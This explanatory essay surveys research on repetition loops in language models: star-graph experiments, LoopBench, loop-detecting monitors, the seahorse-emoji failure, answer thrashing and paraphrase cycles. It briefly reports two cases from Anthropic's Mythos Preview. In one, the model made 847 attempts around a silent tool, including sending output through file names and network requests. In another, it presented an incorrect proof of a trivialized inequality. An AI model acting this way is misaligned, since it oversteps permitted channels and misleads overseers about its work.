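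The OpenThinker3 students loop more often than their teacher. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop equally often, so something must have gone wrong in the learning. Pipis and colleagues found the same gap on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports a related failure in a 9-billion-parameter model. After drilling on repeated solutions and then further instruction training, the model reached its 32,768-token limit on 28.8 percent of its AIME responses, and 53 percent of those responses were loops.

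### When the next step is hard and going back is easy

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which errors in learning could produce loops. In the first, a student model learns from a teacher that usually takes the right next step but sometimes goes back to an earlier one. The right step varies from problem to problem, and the student may be unable to tell which one applies. Going back is the same simple move every time, so the student learns it easily.

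Their Proposition 3.1 makes this exact. Suppose there are $n$ equally common kinds of context, each with its own correct hard action. In contexts of kind $i$, the training data take the hard action $a_i$ with probability $1-p$ and an easy action $a_0$ with probability $p$. A learner that can't tell the contexts apart has to use the same probabilities $q_0, q_1, \dots, q_n$ everywhere. Training pushes it to maximize the average log-probability of the data:

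$$p \ln q_0 + \frac{1-p}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q_i$$

The best it can do is to match how often each action occurs overall, which gives

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With five hard actions and $p = 0.3$, the teacher moves forward 70 percent of the time. The student also gives 70 percent to moving forward, but splits it evenly over five options, so each gets 14 percent. Greedy decoding picks the single most likely option, which is going back at 30 percent, so the student goes back every time. This happens whenever the number of hard actions, $n$, is greater than $(1-p)/p$. At $p = 0.3$ that is about 2.3, so three indistinguishable options are enough.

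Pipis and colleagues call this *risk aversion*, a term from economics for preferring a safe outcome to a gamble. The term overstates the result, because the student gives the easy action the same probability as the teacher did and so has no added preference for it. The student differs only in how it divides the remaining probability among the forward moves.

To test the idea, they trained small transformers from scratch on a maze-like puzzle called a star graph. A start point leads to a central root, which has five branches, each four steps long. The goal is at the end of one branch. Each example lists the connections in scrambled order, then the start and the goal, then a walk. At each step, the walk moves toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

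The only hard choice is at the root, because every other position has one way forward. A student whose input is only its current position therefore repeats a two-step cycle, going from the start to the root and then resetting. A transformer's input includes the whole walk, so it might in principle use that history to get out, but the 85-million-parameter model also mostly went back and forth. With greedy decoding it reached the goal in 5.48 percent of cases, while picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20 percent.

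The loops disappeared when Pipis and colleagues shortened the branches to two steps, which made the right branch easier to learn. They came back when the model was made smaller. With short branches and greedy decoding, the full 12-layer model never returned from root to start, while a 2-layer model did so about 10 times per puzzle and a 1-layer model about 53 times. This matches real model families, where looping is more common in small models and on hard problems.

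These loops also don't depend on self-reinforcement. The probability of resetting stayed near 0.3 or drifted down as the loop went on. It climbed toward one only when the researchers added endless loops to the training data, at a rate of one walk in a thousand.

In an earlier version of the paper, the star-graph training failed to mask the filler tokens that pad sequences to equal length. Pipis and colleagues retrained the affected models and corrected the figures. Some details changed, including how strongly confidence builds up, but both mechanisms still held. The error did not affect the AIME results.

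### Returning to the same wrong branch

In the second mechanism, no step is hard to learn. The teacher picks one of the five branches at random, follows it to the end, and goes back to the root if the goal isn't there. A perfect student would give each branch a probability of 0.2 at every visit to the root. The trained model came close, with errors on the order of 0.05, but a branch that was slightly more likely than the others at one visit was usually still more likely at the next.

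Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, even when its lead is small. Under greedy decoding, the model visited its most visited branch an average of 11.84 times per puzzle, and only 44.43 percent of walks reached the goal. At the positive temperatures tested, accuracy rose to about 99 percent.

Copying its last choice can't explain all of the consistency in how the model ranked branches at the root. The researchers found that the second-ranked branch was the same on 60 percent of consecutive visits, compared with 80 percent for the top-ranked branch. Greedy decoding never picks the second-ranked branch, so the walk contained no earlier choice of it to copy.

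Errors in learning explain the looping less completely here than in the first mechanism. Part of the cause is that the teacher's method depends on random choice, which greedy decoding removes. Even a perfect student would face an exact five-way tie under greedy decoding, and a program that always broke ties in favor of the same branch would loop just as badly.

Pipis and colleagues then changed the teacher to favor branches it had not tried. It lowered the probability of each visited branch by 0.1 and divided that probability equally among the unvisited branches. After one failed attempt, the visited branch had a probability of 0.1 and the others had 0.225 each. After four failed attempts, the last branch had 0.6. These gaps between visited and unvisited branches were much larger than the model's errors. The student trained on these walks reached the goal every time with greedy decoding and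 never revisited a branch.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In its model of reasoning, the system tries a solution, marks a step as wrong and tries again. If marking a wrong step makes the system less likely to repeat it, and the marks are accurate enough, the search finds a correct solution efficiently. If marking it makes the system more likely to repeat it, the overall chance of a correct solution falls with each attempt.

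A third experiment combines both mechanisms and shows how a student can favor a branch that has already failed. There are ten branches, and the teacher gives 0.5 to the correct one and 0.125 to each of four wrong ones. At first the student can't tell the branches apart. Once it has tried a wrong one, it can recognize that branch, so its best estimate for it is 0.125. The other nine remain indistinguishable and share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each. The branch that just failed is therefore the most probable option, and greedy decoding takes it again. The trained model behaved much as this calculation predicts, visiting its favorite branch 16.89 times on average and solving 15 percent of the puzzles.

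### What a higher temperature repairs

Raising the temperature helps a model leave a loop but doesn't improve its knowledge of which move is right. Pipis and colleagues tested this in a version of the first puzzle where the teacher sometimes explores wrong branches. At temperature 1, the student took 67.4 steps on average, while a perfect learner would take 24.6. Under the same length limit, the student reached the goal in 72 percent of cases and the teacher in nearly all.

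In the second puzzle, the student had learned almost the right probabilities, and at temperature 1 its walks were about as long as the teacher's (29.6 steps against 29.9). So raising the temperature works well when a loop comes from small errors that greedy decoding magnifies, but poorly when the model hasn't learned the correct next step. Real models look more like the latter. At high temperature, the OpenThinker3 students mostly stopped looping on AIME problems, but their responses were still considerably longer than those of their teacher, QwQ-32B.

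Temperature also interacts with the cutoff in nucleus sampling. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, show that if a program applies temperature $T$ before a cutoff with threshold $\pi$, a repeated token with probability $q$ is certain to be chosen once

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} \ge T \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

With a threshold of 0.9, this happens at $q = 0.9$ for $T = 1$, at 0.82 for $T = 0.7$ and at 0.61 for $T = 0.2$. A low temperature can therefore make leaving the loop impossible even when the model gives other tokens more than a third of the probability before temperature scaling. Pipis and colleagues kept each model's default cutoff, so their curves may combine this effect with the loss of randomness.

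Penalizing repetition directly can make a model worse at mathematics, where a correct solution has to repeat expressions. Chen and Wang tested DRY, a widely used penalty that grows with the length of the repeated passage, and found that it lowered accuracy on two sets of math problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points. A penalty based on how many times the same continuation has already occurred kept accuracy at its normal level. With that penalty, only one of 1,800 structured outputs, such as lists and records, ran to the length limit.

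### LoopBench and two kinds of loop

*Circular Reasoning* instead uses tasks chosen because they cause loops. Its benchmark, LoopBench, has 700 problems, 100 of each of seven types. Three types are long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method (a way of finding roots by successive approximation). The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, path planning on a grid, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, and logic problems about what people know. The instructions tell the model to show every step.

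The paper distinguishes *number loops*, in which a string of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens, from *statement loops*, in which one or more sentences repeat. The rates below are for temperature 0.6, or for the default settings of models the researchers used through a company's service.

| Model | Number loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 17% | 45% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (reasoning) | 28% | 13% |
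| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no long reasoning) | 25% | 0.6% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, thinking (service) | 19% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking (service) | 5% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking (service) | 4% | 0.3% |

Number loops occur in every kind of model, so statement loops are better evidence about reasoning. But the rates come from problems designed to cause loops. On AIME 2025, the open reasoning models looped in at most 10 percent of responses at this temperature, and most of the service models never looped.

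The number loops need careful interpretation because a correct answer can also repeat. One long-division problem asks for 250 decimal places of 1/193, whose digits repeat every 192 places. Another asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros. If a model uses one token per digit, the 500-token rule would count those zeros as a loop. The paper reports capping the required precision at 500 digits, but this problem exceeds that cap.

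Sampling more randomly, at temperature 1 instead of 0.1, reduced statement loops from 61 to 4 percent in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 33 to 9 percent in Phi-4-reasoning. But number loops in Phi-4-reasoning rose from 20 to 39 percent, perhaps because more runs got far enough to reach the digits.

### Whether larger models loop less

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less. *Circular Reasoning* reports no significant correlation with size and concludes that the cause lies in how models generate text, not in limited capacity. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

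- Pipis and colleagues used contest problems, greedy decoding and no repetition penalty. The LoopBench rates come from stress tests at temperatures of 0.1 and above, with a repetition penalty of 1.1 for the open models.
- The smallest reasoning model in the first study has 1.5 billion parameters. In the second it has 7 billion, which leaves out the range where loops were most common.
- Pipis and colleagues compared models within a family. *Circular Reasoning* draws its conclusion from models with different makers and training, and partly from a recent 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that looped less than much larger ones.

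Sorting the LoopBench rates by family removes much of the disagreement. These are again for temperature 0.6.

| Family and type of loop | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, all loops | 62% (7B) | 56% (14B) | 50% (32B) |
| Qwen3, statement loops | 10% (8B) | 5% (14B) | 4% (32B) |
| Qwen3, number loops | 19% (8B) | 22% (14B) | 26% (32B) |

Both studies tested the R1-Distill-Qwen family and found that larger models loop less. In LoopBench, this holds at all three temperatures. In Qwen3, statement loops become rarer with size while number loops become more common, so the total barely changes. A larger model may keep writing digits for longer before stopping. The repetition penalty probably does little to prevent this, because after a few dozen decimal places all ten digits have appeared and carry the penalty.

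Among models with the same training, larger ones therefore seem to get into fewer statement loops. Differences in training can outweigh the effect of size, which fits an explanation based on what a model has learned at least as well as one based on how it generates text.

### Circling in meaning before circling in words

*Circular Reasoning* also tracks a model's entropy and internal activity as a loop begins. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it is zero when one token is certain. It goes up and down during normal reasoning but drops abruptly toward zero at the onset of a loop. The model's internal activity also becomes almost identical from one repetition to the next.

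The researchers represented each sentence by the model's average internal activity while writing it, then grouped sentences with similar activity into 200 clusters. The sequence of clusters began to cycle well before any text repeated. The wording still varied, but the model kept repeating the same few steps, such as "Wait, maybe I misread the problem."

An assumption about the answer can keep such a cycle going, as one of the paper's examples shows. Qwen3-32B was working on a puzzle about twelve people who are each either a liar or a truth-teller. It found two consistent solutions, one with five truth-tellers and one with four. It reasoned that such puzzles normally have a single solution, concluded that it must have made a mistake, and searched again. Each search led back to the same two solutions and the same conclusion, until the text repeated word for word.

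The model had already solved the puzzle correctly. J claims that A and B are both truthful, but A says that B is lying, so J must be a liar. Working through the other statements from there leaves exactly two consistent assignments, the two that the model found. This loop has the form of a corrective oscillation, with "one solution" as the set point. Correction could not reach it, because the only error was the assumption that the puzzle had one solution.

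The paper describes the cycle in the model's internal activity as a sign of a limit cycle. The plots do show a closed path, but a model that keeps processing the same text will show one whether or not the loop attracts nearby trajectories. Testing for attraction requires a perturbation. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) perturbed ordinary reasoning in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model that looped on 76 percent of AIME responses. They made a tiny change to the numerical form of the prompt and used greedy decoding. In about 90 percent of cases, the outputs with and without the change stayed identical for a while, then differed by one token and rapidly diverged. In a limit cycle, nearby trajectories converge instead. If this model's loops are limit cycles, small differences that grow during ordinary reasoning must shrink once the model is in a loop. Applying the same perturbation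 inside a loop would test this.

*Circular Reasoning* tested one larger disturbance, inserting an instruction like "Conclude now and provide the answer" after a few repetitions. Depending on the model, 58 to 82 percent of runs in statement loops then finished their chain of thought within 4,000 tokens. These figures include runs that gave a wrong answer. The paper did not test inserting an irrelevant sentence for comparison, so the interruption alone may explain the result.

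### Warning signs

Because the cycle in meaning comes first, a program could in principle detect a loop before the text repeats. *Circular Reasoning* trained a simple classifier to tell loops from normal reasoning by the model's internal activity, and then added up its scores from sentence to sentence with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Here $x_i$ is the score of sentence $i$ and $r$ is the average score in normal runs. One suspicious sentence raises the sum a little, and normal sentences bring it back down. A series of suspicious sentences makes the sum build up. The alarm goes off when the sum stays above a threshold for several sentences.

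Across eight models, the detector caught 64 to 76 percent of statement loops before the repetition began, typically about 45 sentences ahead, but it raised false alarms on 24 to 34 percent of normal runs. The test sets contained similar numbers of looping and normal runs, whereas in ordinary use most runs are normal. If 5 percent of runs loop, and the detector catches 76 percent of them with false alarms on 28 percent of the rest, about one alarm in eight is correct. An alarm this unreliable could be used to trigger a gentle reminder, but not to stop a run.

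Monitoring only the model's confidence works even less well. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that low entropy can mean steady progress as well as a loop. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) illustrates this with artificial token streams. A monitor based on token probabilities detected 42 percent of confident loops and raised an alarm on 63 percent of healthy streams. A detector that also checked for repetition caught every loop with no false alarms, although real text would be less clear-cut.

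### Teacher and student from the same starting text

Pipis and colleagues took two AIME problems on which the smaller OpenThinker3 model got stuck and cut off its output where the loops began. They then had both that model and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from the same text.

In the first problem, twelve letters are paired into two-letter words, the words are sorted alphabetically, and the solver must find the probability that the last one contains G. The student kept restating that each word has its letters in alphabetical order. It looped in all five greedy continuations, while the teacher never looped. The teacher's continuations took two forms, one that reached the correct answer and one that missed a case. The researchers also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for any of the key insights. GPT-5 found at least one insight in 34 of the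 teacher's continuations and in 1 of the student's.

In the second problem, about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, the student made an error that led to a contradiction. It went back, made the same error and reached the contradiction again. When the teacher continued from the first contradiction, it found and fixed the error in all five greedy continuations. The student repeated the error two or three more times, then corrected it and moved on to the next part of the problem.

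For a language model, the text is the state, so the teacher and student began in the same state and applied different rules to it. A way forward existed, but the student gave it too little probability, so the text itself did not force the loop. This favors the *lost control* reading. The student also went straight back to work on the problem after escaping the second loop. If the loop had served some other goal, we would expect the student to return to it or pursue that goal another way. At temperature 1, the student found an insight on the first problem in 8 of 50 attempts, which suggests that it had the ability, though weakly. However, this evidence is narrow because it comes from one pair of models and a few hand-picked passages.

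The student soon got stuck again on the second problem. It had already found all the sets of three digits that add up to 17, but it kept writing out the same line of sums. Given this later text, the teacher fell into the same loop in all five greedy continuations. At temperature 0.7, it made progress in 34 of 50 attempts, compared with 10 for the student. The text now contained several rounds of the student's confused reasoning, and a model that could have solved the problem from the earlier text was copying the line too. The *no goal* reading fits the loop better at this stage. A run can begin as a failed attempt at a problem and end as plain repetition.

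## Answers that a model keeps correcting and getting wrong again

In some loops, the model points out its own mistakes. According to the *Seahorse Benchmark* website, an X user posted a screenshot on September 6, 2025, of ChatGPT failing to recognize that there is no seahorse emoji, and people began asking other models about it. In one shared exchange, GPT-5 offered a unicorn, a dragon, merpeople, a merman beside a horse, the unicorn again, a shrimp, a horse and a jellyfish, and rejected each in turn.

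Unicode, the standard that gives every character on a computer its own number, has never included a seahorse emoji. Get Info's *Long time no sea* reports that an earlier set had one, but today's phones and computers can't display it as a character.

### From one missing emoji to many wrong ones

Theia Vogel analyzed the failure in a 2025 post, *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* She suggests two reasons for the false belief that a seahorse emoji exists, both quoted in the blog post *llms and the seahorse emoji*. Many people remember one, so the training text may contain their claims. Alternatively, models and people may both generalize from the many other sea animals in Unicode. Someone formally proposed a seahorse emoji, but the proposal failed in 2018.

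To see what happens inside a model, Vogel used the *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. A transformer represents its current position in the text as a vector, or list of numbers, and each layer adds another vector to it. After the last layer, the output layer turns the result into a logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the output layer to the vector from an intermediate layer, showing which tokens the model would favor if it stopped there.

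According to *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026), Vogel found that the late layers build something that works like "seahorse" plus "emoji". This is how a model would normally prepare to write an emoji. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation by Brian Huang of what comes next. The output layer compares the vector $h$ with a stored vector $w_i$ for each token by taking their dot product, which is larger the better they match. If $h$ is roughly the sum of a seahorse part $s$ and an emoji part $e$, the logit of token $i$ is

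$$z_i = w_i \cdot h \approx w_i \cdot s + w_i \cdot e$$

Real vectors have thousands of entries, but a few invented scores are enough to show the effect.

| Token | Match with "seahorse" | Match with "emoji" | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse emoji | 7 | 10 | 17 | 73% |
| Tropical fish emoji | 6 | 10 | 16 | 27% |
| The word "seahorse" | 10 | 0 | 10 | under 0.1% |

A seahorse emoji that scored 10 on both parts would have a logit of 20 and a probability of about 94 percent. Without it, the probabilities of the remaining tokens must still add up to one, so the horse gets 73 percent. The model produces the horse with high confidence, and one can't tell from that probability that the best match is missing.

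No sequence of tokens can produce a seahorse emoji, because Unicode has no code point for one. Spicker attributes the failure to the lack of a seahorse token, but that alone wouldn't prevent a model from writing the emoji, because many models can build a rare character out of several smaller tokens.

Once the program adds the horse to the context, the context contains a horse where there should be a seahorse. The model takes this as input and continues with a correction, such as "Wait, that's a horse." But the correction applies only to the horse, and the claim that a seahorse emoji exists is still in the context. The model therefore builds the same combination again, and the output layer again picks something close to it. Spicker writes that the growing list of rejected emoji pushes the model away from each previous answer. This explains why GPT-5 kept changing animals, whereas a self-reinforcing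 loop would have repeated one.

The evidence for the internal part of this account is limited. Spicker lists GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 as part of Vogel's analysis, but the logit lens requires access to a model's internal activity, and only Llama 3 has public weights. For the other models, the explanation relies on their similar behavior. The lens can also mislead. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it fails to produce plausible predictions for some models, and that different layers may represent the same feature differently. The lens can only display tokens in the model's vocabulary, which has no seahorse emoji, so researchers have to infer the combination from separate signs of "seahorse" and "emoji". A stronger test would replace the seahorse part of the vector with "dolphin" and check whether the model then writes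 a dolphin emoji and stops.

### What ends the search

According to Spicker, some models eventually settle into a cycle, while others give up, accept something close enough or reach the output length limit. The other way to end the repeated corrections is to drop the assumption that the emoji exists.

Spicker argues that more factual training can't fix the problem, because the model's knowledge of the world is correct and only its means of expression falls short. This seems wrong, because the model also falsely claims that Unicode contains a seahorse emoji, and all its later attempts depend on that claim. Teaching the model that no such emoji exists would remove the basis for those attempts.

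Results from newer models support this view. In *is there a seahorse emoji*, a page by the company Opper, all six models tested answered no, including GPT-5.4. They may have learned this from the many articles about the 2025 failure. On another Opper page, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered no, but Grok 4.20 answered yes and gave the emoji's Unicode number as U+1F9AC, which is the bison. Grok's answer didn't loop. It gave the number without a picture, so no wrong animal appeared in the text to contradict the claim. But in both tests, Opper asked only whether the emoji exists. Asking a model to show it would be a harder test.

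### A correct answer that the model fails to write

A similar loop can occur when the target does exist. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes "answer thrashing", in which a model in training goes back and forth between two answers. In the published example, the model has to find the area $S$ of a triangle and reaches this equation:

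$$-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12$$

Multiplying both sides by −2 gives $S = 24$. The model does this correctly but gives 48 as its final answer. It writes "I keep writing 48 by accident" and tries again, with the same result. Later it switches to capital letters and suggests that a demon has possessed it. At the end, it derives 24 again but puts 48 in the answer box.

Anthropic suspects that an error in the training data caused this. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The label for this problem was wrong, so the program had rewarded 48 more than the correct answer, 24. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong labels, and believes the model had memorized the rewarded answer while its reasoning still led to the correct one.

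Two internal measurements on this transcript support that explanation. An attribution graph, which traces an output back to the features that contributed to it, linked the written 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. An activation oracle, a model that describes another model's internal activity in words, produced descriptions such as "the standard answer is 48" when applied to a token in the problem statement. Both results suggest that the model recalled the answer before it had calculated anything. However, Anthropic reports these measurements for only one transcript.

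Anthropic also found a feature for panic and anxiety that was active during thrashing, but it was also active in many long chains of thought with no expressed distress. A frustration feature was active in some thrashing episodes and when the model got stuck on an integral.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model announced in April 2026, reports answer thrashing in around 0.01 percent of training transcripts, about 70 percent less often than for Opus 4.6. That implies a rate of roughly 0.03 percent for Opus 4.6. The panic feature was active in about 0.5 percent of Opus 4.6's reinforcement learning episodes, more than ten times the rate of thrashing, so it would be a poor way to detect thrashing.

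The later card also reports thrashing on variable names in code as well as on numerical answers, so wrong labels can't be the only cause. Anthropic now thinks that memorized sequences in general can cause thrashing.

To see how an episode develops, Anthropic averaged the model's internal representations of emotion concepts over 40 examples. "Stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing and returned to normal when it recovered. "Safe", "content" and "calm" fell and rose again over the same period. Because the change begins with the first error, it looks more like a result of the error than a cause. It could also just reflect the angry text the model is writing.

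### Correction with a target out of reach

Both cases have the parts of a corrective oscillation. The set point is a seahorse emoji in one and the calculated answer in the other. The model reads its own output, writes that the output is wrong and tries again, but the error returns in the next attempt.

The missing seahorse emoji resembles a problem with a heater that has only two settings, one that holds a room at 18 degrees and another that holds it at 22. If the thermostat is set to 20, the controller switches between them indefinitely. Likewise, the emoji vocabulary has entries close to a seahorse but no seahorse. The analogy is limited because the room stays close to 20 degrees on average, and the thermostat measures whether it is too hot or too cold, whereas "That's a dragon" doesn't indicate which emoji would be closer. The model's attempts are more like a search than a series of adjustments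 toward a target. GPT-5's sequence of animals also had no fixed period, so it fits the idea of corrective oscillation better than the definition of a limit cycle.

Answer thrashing comes closer to a limit cycle, because the answer alternates between the same two values even though the wording changes. The model's written objections to 48 disturb the text considerably, yet it writes 48 again. Thrashing may also involve self-reinforcement, since each 48 in the context is another copy for the model to repeat. Deleting the earlier copies and letting the model continue would show how much they contribute.

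A model's "wait, no" can be both a learned pattern of text and an error signal. People often write the phrase after a mistake, so a model can learn to produce it without any mechanism for aiming at a target, which is one objection to calling it an error signal. But the learned phrase still works as an error signal if it appears after wrong answers and stops after right ones.

Anthropic's later findings are some evidence that the model does stop once it reaches the right answer. In most thrashing episodes, Mythos Preview recovered and completed the task or gave the user the correct response. This resembles a test in which we bring about the supposed target and see whether the model stops there, and stopping favors the *lost control* reading. But Opus 4.6 wrote the right answer, 24, several times and went back to 48, so a brief appearance of the right answer isn't enough.

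Episodes can also end without success. Mythos Preview sometimes gave up on avoiding the wrong answer and returned an empty list. In a related case, the model had to use a command-line tool that returned no output. It made 847 attempts, including writing its output into file names and sending it through network requests, and finally drafted an apology for being unable to answer. When one route was blocked, it looked for others to the same result, as the *lost control* reading predicts. In another case, the model had to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The episode ended because the model switched to an easier target, a trivial version with some variables set to zero. It went over that approach 56 times and presented an incorrect proof.

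### Whether 48 is a second objective

Opus 4.6 eventually gave 48 as its final answer, which was the answer training had rewarded. It succeeded by that measure, so one could read the loop as a conflict between the objectives of solving the problem and giving the rewarded answer.

But an objective should affect the means a system chooses. If the model were working toward 48, we would expect it to adjust the calculation to reach it, or at least to argue for that answer. It does jump from the equation to $S = 48$ at one point, but then checks the step and gets 24. Later it proposes to accept 48 and move on, without giving a reason why 48 would be right. Its last calculation contradicts the answer directly below it. The "say 48" feature was also active before the reasoning began, which fits a response triggered by the wording of the problem. The variable names in the Mythos Preview examples also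 count against an objective, because it's hard to see what goal a particular name would serve.

A competing habit therefore explains the evidence better than a second objective. Retraining the model with the correct label wouldn't distinguish the two, because it should weaken either one. A better test would be to block the token "48" and let the model continue. If 48 is only a habit, the model should write 24 and stop. If it wrote "forty-eight" instead, that would be weak evidence of a second objective, since the same habit could favor both spellings. A new calculation that reached 48 by different steps would be much stronger evidence.

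## Rewriting and conversations that settle into a repeating pattern

In the loops described so far, a model reads its own earlier output within a single text. A loop can also form across separate requests, when a program sends a model's finished answer back to it as the next input. Wang and colleagues asked a model to paraphrase a text, then to paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The wording tended to alternate between two versions, although even a short sentence has many possible paraphrases.

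In one example, GPT-4o-mini repeatedly rewrote a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate. In round seven, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard to prevent" domination by a majority. In round eight, it "acts as a protection to stop" that domination, and in round nine it is a safeguard again. Round nine doesn't match round seven exactly, because it keeps the word "simple", which round eight added before "majority".

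### Measuring a two-step cycle

Wang and colleagues tested eight models on 1,000 English sentences and four of them on 400 Chinese ones. To measure how closely each version $T_i$ matched the one from two rounds earlier, they used the edit distance $d$. This is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For $M$ rounds, the degree of two-step periodicity is

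$$\tau = 1 - \frac{d(T_1,T_3) + d(T_2,T_4) + \dots + d(T_{M-2},T_M)}{M-2}$$

If every version is identical to the one two rounds before, $\tau$ is 1.

| Model (English sentences) | $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 |

For comparison, a single paraphrase has an edit distance of about 0.68 from its source, so a model that never returned to earlier wording might score around 0.3. $\tau$ would also be 1 if the text stopped changing, so a high value doesn't prove a cycle. But when the researchers compared every pair of rounds, the even-numbered versions resembled one another, as did the odd-numbered ones, and neighboring versions differed more.

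The procedure made repetition likely. In each round, the program drew ten candidate paraphrases at a temperature of 0.6 and kept the most probable one, so the choice was nearly deterministic. A deterministic rule applied to a finite set of texts must eventually repeat, but that doesn't explain why the repetition starts within 15 rounds or why the period is two. When the program kept a random candidate instead, the cycle weakened with little loss of meaning. Keeping the least probable candidate also weakened the cycle, but the text drifted further from the original meaning.

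### Why tasks that can be undone favor two steps

If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. Wang and colleagues call such tasks invertible and argue that invertibility encourages cycles. An idealized case shows why the period would be two. Let $s(A,B)$ be the probability that the model rewrites A as B. Suppose this is the same in both directions, and that the program always takes the most probable rewrite. Going back to the previous version is always an option, so the step the program takes must be at least as probable as going back:

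$$s(T_{n+1},T_{n+2}) \ \ge\ s(T_{n+1},T_n) \ =\ s(T_n,T_{n+1})$$

The probability of the chosen step therefore never falls. Because there are finitely many texts, it must eventually stop rising, and then no rewrite is more probable than going back to the previous version. If there are no ties, the model goes back and alternates between the two versions from then on. It can't settle on a single version because a copy doesn't count as a paraphrase.

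Real models are not symmetric in this way, at least at first. A sentence that a person wrote may be an unlikely rewrite of its own paraphrase. Wang and colleagues measured this with perplexity and found that predicting the earlier version from the later one was at first much harder than the reverse. The gap closed within the 15 rounds, so the assumption of symmetry roughly holds once the text has reached wording that the model favors.

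Another experiment supports this explanation. When the model saw the previous version as well as the current one and had to write something different from both, the period rose from two to three. The most recent version it was allowed to return to was now three rounds back.

Other invertible tasks gave similar results on whole paragraphs. The score was 0.87 for translating back and forth, 0.86 for polishing, 0.83 for clarifying and 0.65 for switching between informal and formal style, compared with 0.80 for paraphrasing. The translation procedure itself imposes a period of two, because the text changes language in every round. Its high score means that a round trip returns almost the same text, so the text is nearly a fixed point of the round trip.

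### Trying to break the cycle

Wang and colleagues tried several ways to disrupt the alternation. They picked one of four prompts at random in each round, and in another experiment they rotated among four models from three companies. The two-step cycle persisted in both experiments, so it isn't specific to one model. A prompt that required more varied grammar lowered $\tau$ from 0.80 to 0.67.

Raising the temperature made successive versions differ more, but they still alternated until the text turned into nonsense. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the program may still have kept the most probable of ten candidates, which would have discarded much of the added randomness.

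They also edited 5 percent of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms barely affected the cycle ($\tau$ fell from 0.77 to 0.73), while random insertions and deletions lowered $\tau$ to 0.66 and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. The edits may account for part of these drops, since two versions with different random edits differ even if the model returns to the same wording. The cycle mostly survives these small disturbances, so it comes close to the working definition of a limit cycle.

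Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to self-reinforcement, but this can't work the way it does when a sentence repeats within one text, because the model normally sees only the latest version and no copies accumulate in its context. Invertibility and a strong tendency toward the most probable wording are enough to explain the result.

### Loops that contract, oscillate or explore

Tacheny sorts loops of this kind by how the meaning of the text changes. A *contractive* loop eventually stays within one cluster of similar meanings. An *oscillatory* loop keeps moving among a few clusters, and an *exploratory* loop never settles.

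His experiment used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at temperature 0.8 and a single starting sentence about music connecting people across cultures. In one loop, he asked the model 50 times to make the sentence slightly more natural without changing its meaning. The text moved from one cluster to a closely related one at around step 20 and stayed there. In the other loop, he asked for a summary and then an abstract negation of its main idea. Each result had little in common with the one before, and no cluster formed.

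Wang and colleagues found paraphrases that alternate in wording, while Tacheny, who measured meaning, never observed oscillation. These results don't necessarily conflict. Two alternating paraphrases mean nearly the same thing, so they fall into one cluster when compared by meaning, and the loop is classified as contractive. Whether a loop counts as a cycle can therefore depend on how finely we describe its state.

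Negating a statement twice restores it, but the prompt also asked for a summary, which discards details that the next step can't recover. Tacheny concludes that the prompt, not the model, determines how the loop behaves. Testing two prompts on one model can't establish this, and there is some evidence against it. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, ran a similar summarize-and-negate loop on GPT-4o-mini and classified it as collapsing into a narrow range of outputs.

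### How much text it takes to move a settled loop

Watching a loop settle shows one path into a basin of attraction, but not how far the basin extends. The most direct way to find out is to push a settled loop into a different state and see where it ends up. Kaplanski did this by inserting text of varying length into 30-step loops, so the size of each push is measured in tokens.

The experiments used three rules for building the next input. An *append* loop adds each output to a growing transcript. A *replace* loop keeps only the latest output. A *dialog* loop keeps the transcript, like an append loop, but labels each turn with a speaker. The main append experiments had GPT-4o-mini continue a text and inserted passages from late in other runs of the same kind, so they looked as if they belonged.

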